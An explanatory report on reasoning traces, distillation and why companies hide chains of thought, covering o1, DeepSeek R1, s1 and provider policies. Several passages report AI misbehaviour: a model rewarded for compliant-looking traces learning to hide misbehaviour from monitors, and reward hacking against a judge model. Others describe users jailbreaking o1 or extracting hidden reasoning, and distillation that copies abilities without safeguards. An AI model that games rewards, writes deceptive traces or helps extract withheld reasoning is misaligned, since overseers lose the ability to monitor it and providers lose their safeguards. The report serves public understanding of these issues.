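# What exposed reasoning traces and distillation reveal about how an AI model was trained

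## Reasoning traces, distillation and what can leak

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers a question. The full text of that working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see a summary instead of the trace. Anthropic and Google now withhold their models' traces as well. One motive is to protect against competitors, who can train their own models on the text another company's model produces, a technique known as distillation. Traces are better training text than answers alone.

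Traces may also hold clues to a company's training method, including which problems it trained the model on, what it rewarded, and the order of the training steps. Someone can copy what a model does without learning how it was trained, and much of the argument about hidden reasoning depends on this distinction.

### A trace, a summary and an answer

Suppose a shop sells pens only in packs of 4 and packs of 7, and a user asks a reasoning model for the largest number of pens that a customer cannot buy exactly. That one request could produce all three of these texts.

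| Reasoning trace | Reasoning summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Packs of 4 and 7. Totals that work: 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16. 13 is missing: 13 − 7 = 6, and neither 13 nor 6 is a multiple of 4. So maybe 13. Wait, try 17. 17 − 7 = 10, no. 17 − 14 = 3, no. 17 is not a multiple of 4 either. So 17 fails and 13 was too low. Now 18 = 4 + 14, 19 = 12 + 7, 20 = 5 × 4, 21 = 3 × 7. Four in a row work, and adding packs of 4 to those gives everything above. So 17. Check with the formula: 4 × 7 − 4 − 7 = 17. Good. | I looked for totals that packs of 4 and 7 cannot make. 17 fails and the next four totals all work, so 17 is the largest. | 17 pens. |

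The trace includes a wrong guess (13), the step that shows it is wrong, a reason to stop searching at 21, and a check. The summary keeps the outcome but omits the wrong guess and nearly all the arithmetic. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, one model does the reasoning and a different one writes the summary. A hidden trace is one that the provider does not show to users; OpenAI used the phrase "hidden chain of thought" when it announced o1.

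Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pen trace is about 150 tokens long, and the answer is three. Real traces are usually much longer. OpenAI gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens in its developer guide, *Reasoning models*.

### How a developer makes a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result, a base model, continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and later plant breeders' rights.

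The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model to reproduce them. For a reasoning model, each example consists of a question, a trace and an answer. According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), this stage gives the model a strong initial leaning towards structured reasoning. Another company's model can write the example traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) expect a company that copies a rival's outputs to use them at this stage, alongside its own starting examples or in place of them.

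Many developers also run preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of its own answers, using people's choice of the better answer in each pair. Lambert sees this stage as mostly about style.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes its own attempts at a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For reasoning, developers choose problems whose results a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, lists typical checks: whether the answer to a maths problem matches the correct one, whether software passes its tests, and whether an agent found the right fact.

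Suppose the model writes eight traces for the pen problem and three of them end in 17. The checker scores those three 1 and the other five 0. In a common form of RL, the update raises the probability of every token in the three successful traces and lowers it for the tokens in the other five. The tokens it raises include those in any wrong step that didn't prevent the trace from ending in 17. Developers repeat this over many problems.

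The checker need not look at the trace. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on problems of this kind with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. Neither reward graded the reasoning, yet the model began checking its own work. The reward helps shape the traces such a model produces, but it does not appear in them, so a reader has to infer what the developer scored.

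Javaheri and colleagues also describe RL as the part of training after pretraining that uses the most computing power. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives one reason RL is inefficient, which is that each attempt yields a small, fixed amount of information however long it is. A thousand-token attempt that ends in the wrong number scores zero, and the score doesn't show which step was wrong. Developers may also alternate between fine-tuning and RL. Javaheri and colleagues count three such cycles at DeepSeek, which used the model produced by RL to write better examples for further fine-tuning. The choice of problems, the checkers, the number of cycles and the settings of each run are all part of the training method, but users don't see any of them directly.

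### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large model into a small one with little loss. Companies routinely distil their own models. Lambert describes laboratories that train a large model for internal use only and use it to make better models for release. Intelligence Community News reported that even the September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying accepts the technique itself as legitimate. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which the teacher's owner forbids. Companies and governments often call this a distillation attack.

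In its simplest form, the copier sends questions to the teacher, stores the text that comes back, and trains the student to reproduce it. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's text, trace first and answer last. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

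Here $p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and all the teacher's earlier tokens. A token to which the student already gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the student changes mostly in response to tokens to which it had given low probability. This method is supervised fine-tuning on examples that the teacher generated. Kim and Rush developed it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016).

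An older and richer form uses the teacher's probabilities and not just its words. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the copier can see those numbers, $p_T$, the student can match them all:

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} p_T(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_S(k \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

The inner sum runs over every possible next token $k$. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gain with a picture of a cat. From the label "cat", a student model learns only that the picture shows a cat. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, the student also learns that this animal looks more like a fox than a dog.

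Outsiders seldom get those numbers. They use a commercial model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests and receive outputs, which returns mostly text. In OpenAI's sample response, the field for token probabilities is an empty list. Even with the numbers, matching them often requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, as Lambert notes, and models from different companies usually don't.

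Withholding the probabilities gives only limited protection, though, because the teacher's text is sampled from them. A token with probability 0.20 turns up about one time in five. Over many samples, the average of the simple loss approaches the full loss, which is why Thinking Machines treats the two as the same objective. A copier who sees only the text needs more of it than one who also sees the probabilities.

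A student trained by imitation learns from text the teacher wrote, which contains the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's. If the student makes an early mistake when it later works alone, it faces a situation it never met in training, and errors can compound. Thinking Machines also cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. One remedy is to have the student write and the teacher grade each token, but this requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, so a customer who receives only the teacher's text cannot do it.

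### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Each token of the teacher's text contributes one term to the loss. OpenAI's guide includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. Someone copying the model from only the visible text would have 162 tokens to train on. With the trace, they would have all 1,186, a little over seven times as many.

What the tokens ask of the student matters more than the count. Fang and colleagues split the probability of the teacher's whole output into two factors, the probability of the trace given the question and the probability of the answer given the question and the trace:

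$$p_T(\text{trace}, \text{answer} \mid x) = p_T(\text{trace} \mid x) \; p_T(\text{answer} \mid x, \text{trace})$$

Answer-only distillation trains the student to go straight from the question to the final answer, without the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a student that has just read the pen problem gives "17" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is 3.9, and the update makes "17" more likely after a question about packs of 4 and 7. That does little to help with packs of 5 and 9, where the answer is 31. With the trace, the student trains on many small steps. Almost any model can predict the 6 after "13 − 7 =", but the student has to learn when to subtract, when to check a first guess and when to stop looking. Those habits carry over to the next problem.

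The ratio of seven still overstates how much a student learns from the trace, because the student would have predicted many of the tokens anyway and learns almost nothing from those. Fang and colleagues also warn that a teacher's reasoning can be noisy, wordy and odd in style, so a student trained to copy it exactly may learn the mannerisms along with the method. Even so, DeepSeek successfully used traces to pass R1's reasoning on to much smaller models.

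### Three kinds of leak

A company that lets outsiders use its model can lose behaviour, training material, or evidence about its training method.

A model's behaviour leaks when a copier trains another model on questions paired with the original model's answers, and with its reasoning traces where the copier can get them. The copier needs many such pairs because the new model learns only a little from each. Javaheri and colleagues observe that a reconstructed trace can differ from the hidden original and still be about as useful for training. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that the Chinese company Moonshot tried both to extract Claude's traces and to reconstruct them.

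Training material leaks when another developer uses a model's output to help train its own model, beyond having that model copy the text. A model can write new practice problems, judge which of two answers is better, or score an attempt. Lambert counts preference data and verification for RL among the ordinary uses of a stronger model's output. Just Security, which publishes analysis of law and national security, describes DeepSeek as having in effect used Claude as a reward model, meaning that Claude's scores would steer the RL of a different system. Such scores work as a reward signal, but they are judgments Claude makes on request and may be quite different from the scores Anthropic used to train Claude. A leak of the developer's own problems or grading rules would be more serious, but it would happen only if they appeared in the model's output.

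Reasoning traces can contain clues about the training method. If every trace follows the same rigid layout, the developer may have rewarded the format. If traces keep referring to hidden tests or to a grader, the model may have trained on tasks that had them. A handful of traces, far too few to train another model on, can contain such clues, but more than one training history usually fits them. For example, the rigid layout could also have come from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning.

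An experiment by Thinking Machines shows how little a model's outputs can reveal about its training method. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics for 70 steps. It then distilled the RL-trained model into the original base model, with the teacher grading each token the student wrote. In fewer than ten steps, the student matched the teacher's score on a mathematics competition, and the gap between the two models' token probabilities fell almost to zero. On problems of that kind, an outsider would have had great trouble telling from the text which model had learned from a checker during RL and which had learned from a teacher.

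The same result shows that a model's behaviour can leak without revealing how the model was trained. RL spends most of its computing power on search, trying variations on a strategy until one earns more reward. The student could skip this search because it only had to learn the final strategy. It needed no answer checker and no record of the strategies that RL had tried and dropped. The conditions were easier than a rival would face, because the teacher and student were trained from the same base model and the teacher's probabilities were available. Learning from the teacher's text alone would probably be slower and produce a less accurate copy, but it wouldn't require knowing the training method either.

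### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the provider hands over.

A copier who sees only the answers is limited to distilling from them and using the model as a judge or a source of problems. Anthropic's newer models now hide the reasoning by default. Anthropic returns the answer, an empty field where the reasoning would be, and an encrypted copy of the trace that the customer can send back in later turns but cannot read. The length of a hidden trace may still be visible. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, and Google does the same for its Gemini models, partly because customers pay for those tokens. An observer can therefore see which problems took the most reasoning tokens.

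All three companies will include a summary of the reasoning with an answer on request. How much a summary reveals depends on how closely it follows the trace. In Anthropic's published example, which finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the summary includes every line of the calculation. Summarizing such a short problem leaves out little, but summarizing a trace of tens of thousands of tokens leaves out far more.

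Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to the AWS documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic now offers no setting that returns the raw text. Full traces let anyone distilling the model train on everything it wrote, and they let readers look for signs of the training method in the model's own words rather than in another model's summary.

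Weights are the most that a developer normally releases. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, read every trace, see the probability of every token and train the model further. OpenAI has released the weights of one model, gpt-oss, and a user in the developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* noted that it gives full access to the reasoning text that the company's hosted models withhold. Someone with the weights does not need distillation to obtain the model's behaviour. However, the weights do not include a record of the training problems, the checkers or the order of the training stages, so the training method must still be inferred unless the developer publishes it.

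## OpenAI hides the reasoning of o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, to ChatGPT users and trusted API customers. It was much better at hard problems than GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, while the full o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The company credited RL for the improvement, and its charts showed o1's scores rising with both more RL and more time to think about each question.

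OpenAI described the training in a few sentences, saying that o1 had learned through RL to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. The company did not disclose the training problems, what the reward signal scored, or the order of the stages.

OpenAI also withheld the traces. ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model, but developers who used the API didn't get even the summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on disclosure policy. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the API returned none of the reasoning tokens but still charged for them as output, and that OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a demanding request. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it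 had tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

### Who the reasons require OpenAI to exclude

OpenAI's main argument was about monitoring. If a trace is readable and accurately reflects what the model is doing, the developer can check it for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. But a model rewarded for compliant-sounding traces may learn to write them while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore said it could not train "policy compliance or user preferences" into the chain of thought. Without that training, a trace may contain things a company would not want its customers to read, and OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought".

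The first part of this argument requires only restraint in training. OpenAI could show every trace to every user and still never train on their reactions. But once customers can read the traces, a company has a reason to make them look better, and according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, OpenAI fears this pressure.

DeepSeek, which shows R1's traces to everyone, did shape them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. DeepSeek kept this reward even though it slightly lowered performance, because people found the result more readable. R1's harmlessness reward model also scored the trace along with the answer. OpenAI had ruled out training the trace for either purpose. This one case suggests that publishing traces leads companies to shape them, but it doesn't prove it, because DeepSeek might have done the same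 with hidden traces.

Better evidence supports the worry about what users would see. DeepSeek's paper gives R1's scores on six safety benchmarks, both with the trace hidden and with it visible. The company ran two of the benchmarks itself and took the other four results from HELM, an independent evaluation platform. Without the company's content filter, the average safety score was 89.7 with the trace hidden and 85.9 with it visible. Most of the gap came from one benchmark, HarmBench, where the score fell from 58 to 35. R1 did badly there on intellectual property, for instance by supplying song lyrics on request. With the filter on, the averages were 96.0 and 95.0. Visible traces therefore expose users to more bad material, but filtering removes most of the difference. However, safety researchers would want to read the same traces that a company would least like the public to see.

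OpenAI also listed user experience as a reason for hiding the reasoning, but didn't elaborate. Tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning would clutter a chat window, but OpenAI could solve that with a collapsed panel or a setting that is off by default.

OpenAI's remaining reason was "competitive advantage". Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. That is a reason to hide traces from ordinary customers, since any of them could be collecting training data, but not from an evaluator who signs a contract and reads a limited number. It also leaves room for publishing a few examples, which OpenAI did in the same announcement.

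Of these reasons, therefore, only competition requires OpenAI to withhold the trace from a developer who wants it, accepts that it may be unpleasant, and will never show it to anyone else. Even competition doesn't require withholding it from everyone outside the company.

The monitoring argument also seems to conflict with the announcement's safety section. There, OpenAI reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought", which meant teaching the model the company's rules and how to reason about them. That sounds a lot like training policy compliance into the trace. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI taught the rules through example traces and then left the trace unscored during RL, but the announcement doesn't say whether it did. Even then, some of the trace's content would come from what OpenAI had taught the model to write.

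### Warnings and objections

People began trying to extract o1's hidden reasoning almost at once, and OpenAI warned some of them by email. The emails said that OpenAI had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. ("Strawberry" was o1's code name.) 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* reported that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received a warning after trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its own rules.

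The enforcement seems to have been crude. Some users told reporters that the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered warnings, and others blamed the word "reasoning". Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) describes a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI who got a warning after telling o1-mini, a smaller model in the series, *not* to mention its reasoning trace. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O1 responses constantly removed for supposedly violating terms of use*, a user complained that the moderation system kept cutting off conversations in which o1 reflected on itself. These users' accounts don't establish what rule OpenAI was applying, but they are consistent with a filter that flagged a topic and had trouble telling attempts to extract the reasoning from idle curiosity.

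Willison, who builds software on language models, objected that developers who can't see how a model handled a complicated prompt have a harder time finding out why it went wrong. He called the policy "a big step backwards". Landymore added that secrecy leaves more of the safety work to OpenAI alone, because outside red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, have less information to work with. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* extends the complaint to auditors, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether a summary was faithful to the trace, let alone whether the trace was faithful to the computation that produced the answer. It proposes graduated access, with full traces for safety researchers and for businesses using a model in critical work, and auditable records for regulators.

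OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment, and the publication quoted the September announcement instead.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that the critics were missing much by not seeing o1's traces. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Kambhampati points to experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers solved problems about as well as models trained on carefully prepared traces. In Kambhampati's view, a trace can improve a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. R1 wrote 30 pages of what Kambhampati calls "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. Kambhampati's "cynical explanation" for o1's hidden traces is that OpenAI didn't want people to notice how incoherent they were.

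If Kambhampati is right, users lost less than they thought, but OpenAI's case for monitoring is also weaker, because it depends on the traces being faithful. OpenAI's competitive reason for hiding the traces still holds, because a student model can benefit from text that is useless as an explanation. Kambhampati agrees that competitors could use raw traces for distillation.

### What outsiders inferred from the published traces

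The samples in the announcement were full traces from o1-preview, and they were outsiders' best evidence about how OpenAI had trained it. Within weeks, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) had counted tokens and recurring phrases in eight of them for *O1 Replication Journey*. A dash in the table means they did not list the word among the most frequent phrases for that trace.

| Sample | Tokens | "Wait" | "Alternatively" |
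|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18,751 | 14 | 7 |
| Cipher | 8,915 | 13 | 21 |
| Crossword | 5,311 | – | – |
| Coding | 3,259 | – | – |
| Science | 2,411 | – | 2 |
| Health science | 1,010 | – | – |
| English | 757 | – | – |
| Safety | 510 | – | – |

They concluded that harder problems get longer traces, and that "wait" and "alternatively" mark the places where the model reconsiders. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI chose the examples, each comes from a different subject, and "wait" is common only in the two longest traces.

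Two doctoral students in mathematics then closely read o1's work on mathematical problems to work out its structure. The model tried an idea, followed it for a while, found a fault and went back. Qin and colleagues thought this looked like a search through a tree, in which the problem is the root, each reasoning step is a branch, and the solver backs up at a dead end. Backing up requires identifying the wrong step, and a reward for the final answer alone doesn't identify it. So they reasoned that producing such traces required a process reward model, a second model that scores each step.

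The researchers tried to build such traces themselves. A small model proposed several possible next steps at each point. With three proposals per step and ten steps, the last layer of the tree would hold 59,049 steps, so a judge model had to cut bad branches early. The best judge they found was OpenAI's own o1-mini. A program then walked through the finished tree, making deliberate detours into some wrong branches and back, and recorded every step. GPT-4o rewrote the result as continuous prose.

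Fine-tuning on 327 of these traces raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on 500 competition problems to 47.0%. The same model scored 38.6% after fine-tuning on direct solutions drawn from the same trees. In a second version of the experiment, which had used different data in the first round of fine-tuning, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. For a small model, then, training on mistakes and their corrections worked better than training on clean solutions. (OpenAI reported 85.5% for o1-preview on problems from the same collection, though matching o1 was not the aim.)

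None of this shows that OpenAI trained o1 in the same way. Qin and colleagues call their account of o1's reasoning hypotheses and admit that they lack the evidence to verify it, although their abstract says they "successfully decoded" the most crucial component of o1. They relied on OpenAI's models, not knowledge of OpenAI's method, to judge which steps were right and how a natural trace should read. In November the same group published *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), which reports surpassing o1-preview by "simple distillation". They had found it easier to copy o1's behaviour than to work out how OpenAI trained it. The second paper also proposes a 100-point checklist for grading how openly replication projects describe their data and methods.

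### DeepSeek's results with the same ideas

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, and its paper describes a much simpler recipe. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero by RL directly on a base model, with no example traces at all. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. DeepSeek's rule-based rewards for the answer and the format gave each attempt $i$ a score $r_i$, and the training algorithm turned the scores into an advantage:

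$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the pen problem from the previous section, where three of the eight attempts were correct, each correct attempt would get an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. That number applies to the whole attempt, and the formula has no term for individual steps.

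Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In a trace DeepSeek published from this period, the model stops, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again.

DeepSeek had also tried the approaches that outsiders attributed to o1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects reached their results, describes two failures that DeepSeek's team recorded from the early stages of the project. The first was with a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge led to reward hacking, in which the model under training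 finds ways to score well without reasoning well, and the judge needed retraining. The second failure was with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It needs a second model to estimate how promising each continuation is, and DeepSeek could not train one well enough for the main model to keep improving through search.

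Two models whose training is public write "wait" and go back to correct themselves, habits that also struck readers of o1's traces. Qin and colleagues' model learned to backtrack by imitating traces assembled from a search tree with step-by-step scores, without RL. R1-Zero learned it from RL on final answers, without search or step scores. An outsider who sees these habits in o1's traces therefore can't tell which kind of training produced them, or conclude from the backtracking that a search algorithm trained o1.

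Later training can also remove the signs of earlier training. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. Before releasing R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. Someone who saw only R1's traces would have had little reason to suspect that an earlier model in the project mixed languages.

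DeepSeek's experience doesn't settle how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI has never published its training method, so outsiders can't check their guesses. DeepSeek failed with step rewards and tree search early in one project, but a team with a different base model, better step labels or more computing power might have made them work. OpenAI did use a "learned scoring function" to choose among 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, which raised o1's score to 93%. But that function ranked samples from a model that already existed, so its use doesn't show whether OpenAI scored individual steps in training. R1-Zero is also a less pure example of RL than it looks. Its base model was trained on web pages that included a great deal of worked reasoning, and RL may have strengthened habits the model had already picked up from them. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's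 models. Whether R1 relied on OpenAI's models in other ways is disputed.

The published traces revealed more about what OpenAI had taught o1 than about the algorithm it had used. The forum user whose conversations kept disappearing had noticed that in one published trace, o1 repeatedly reminded itself to follow its guidelines. A reader could reasonably infer that OpenAI had trained it to reason about written rules, and the safety section of the announcement confirms this. The algorithm is harder to identify because, while rules leave their own wording in a trace, the word "wait" can result from rewarding either correct answers or individual steps.

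### Other companies follow

Google at first let developers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning in AI Studio, its web tool for developers, although it had already removed that text from the API. In 2025 it replaced the reasoning in AI Studio with summaries too. Developers objected in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*, with complaints much like Willison's. One told Google that it was no longer possible to diagnose problems accurately, and another described repeatedly guessing at the cause of a failure.

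Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that very few people read the reasoning in the consumer app and that summaries made a better product there. He conceded that raw thoughts were clearly valuable to developers, and said that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio and that in the long term they might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems". He did not mention competitors, though VentureBeat listed preventing distillation as a likely motive. In June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API still returned no raw thoughts.

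For a while, Anthropic still showed users the full reasoning, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* rated its policy the most open for that reason. Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, as its developer guide *Extended thinking* described in mid-2025.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning traces, a popular feature that put pressure on American companies to show theirs. VentureBeat named R1 and QwQ-32B, another open model, as the natural alternatives for businesses that wanted to see the reasoning. Developers that release a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, have little to gain from hiding its traces.

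Companies have added more restrictions since 2024 to the models they keep on their own servers. OpenAI now offers API customers the reasoning summaries they lacked at o1's launch, but a customer may first have to verify its organisation, according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026. On several recent Claude models, a request that tries to get the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused, and Anthropic labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

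Anthropic went further in the second half of 2026, after some customers found ways to make Claude reveal the contents of the encrypted reasoning that its API returns. OpenAI and Google also return encrypted reasoning for their models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back in the same conversation that produced it, and on some models only the account that created it, or a linked account, can use it. The conversation check began with accounts opened from 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and covers every account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It can also cause errors for honest customers whose software shortens or rewrites a long conversation as it goes, and some developers have to change their programs.

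In 2024, OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic names distillation in the title of its notice and describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. It also warns that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI's announcement did not include this safety reason.

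## Small models trained on visible reasoning traces

When Google and DeepSeek let users read their models' reasoning, anyone could save the text and train on it. Several research groups did so in early 2025 and published their data and scores. DeepSeek did the same with its own model's reasoning. Their results give a fair idea of how much readable traces help someone trying to copy a model.

### Imitation before reasoning traces

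Before o1, people who copied a commercial model usually had only its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how well a model trained on such answers could imitate ChatGPT. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, using ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and ChatGPT responses from a research collection. In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

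The workers were mostly judging style. On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training them on more ChatGPT text didn't help. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong.

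Imitating ChatGPT worked much better on a narrow task. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on those questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT across the board would take an enormous dataset, and that open developers would gain more from building better base models.

By 2025, developers who distilled other models had better open models to train, and they also had reasoning traces to train them on. Either change could explain why distillation started to work. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared short worked solutions with long reasoning traces as training text for the same student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model averaged 54.2% on four sets of competition mathematics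 before further training, 43.8% after training on the short solutions, and 66.3% after training on about 4,600 long traces. A better student can't explain the gap, because both runs started from the same model. However, the short solutions came from a public dataset and the traces from a reasoning model, so the two texts differed in more than length.

### A thousand traces from Gemini

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, most in mathematics, and sent each one to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, whose API at the time returned the model's reasoning. The traces averaged about 3,600 tokens each and totaled more than 200 million.

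"s1: Simple test-time scaling" selected 1,000 training examples, less than 2% of those collected. It discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. It then drew from the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for the similar H800, that would cost about $14. This estimate excludes the cost of collecting the traces and of the experiments that led to the final selection. The 1,000 examples contained about 4.7 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the largest amount that had failed to improve the ChatGPT copies.

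The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for its teacher. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues also report 56.7% on the AIME with budget forcing, in which software adds the word "Wait" when the student is about to stop reasoning, so that it continues. The student did not learn this from Gemini, so 50.0% is the better measure of the effect of training on the traces.

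The choice of examples made a large difference. With 1,000 traces chosen at random from the filtered pool, the student scored 36.7% on the AIME. With 1,000 chosen only to cover many subjects, it scored 26.7%, the same as with no training. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3% but used 394 chip-hours instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues saw no substantial gain from the larger set. But the AIME has only 30 problems, so it could easily miss a useful improvement. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

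Training on incomplete traces worked less well. When the researchers cut every example off at 4,096 tokens, about three quarters of the examples lost their endings. The student then scored 30.0% and wrote about 21,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, three times as many as without the cutoff. Too few of its training examples reached an answer, so it took longer to give one.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

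DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1, and trained them on about 800 times as many examples as s1 used. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a dataset of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. About 600,000 of the examples contain reasoning. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and some come from the training data for V3, the company's general-purpose model.

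DeepSeek also used this dataset to fine-tune R1 itself. The distilled models were therefore trained on some of the same checked and cleaned data as their teacher, which an outsider collecting R1's responses would not have had. DeepSeek estimates that creating the dataset cost $10,000 in computing, compared with $202,000 for training R1-Zero and $82,000 for training R1. None of these figures includes the cost of training the base model.

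The students were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained them by supervised fine-tuning alone. The table gives percentage scores for three of the students, R1, two commercial models without long reasoning, and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by RL without a teacher. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
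|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
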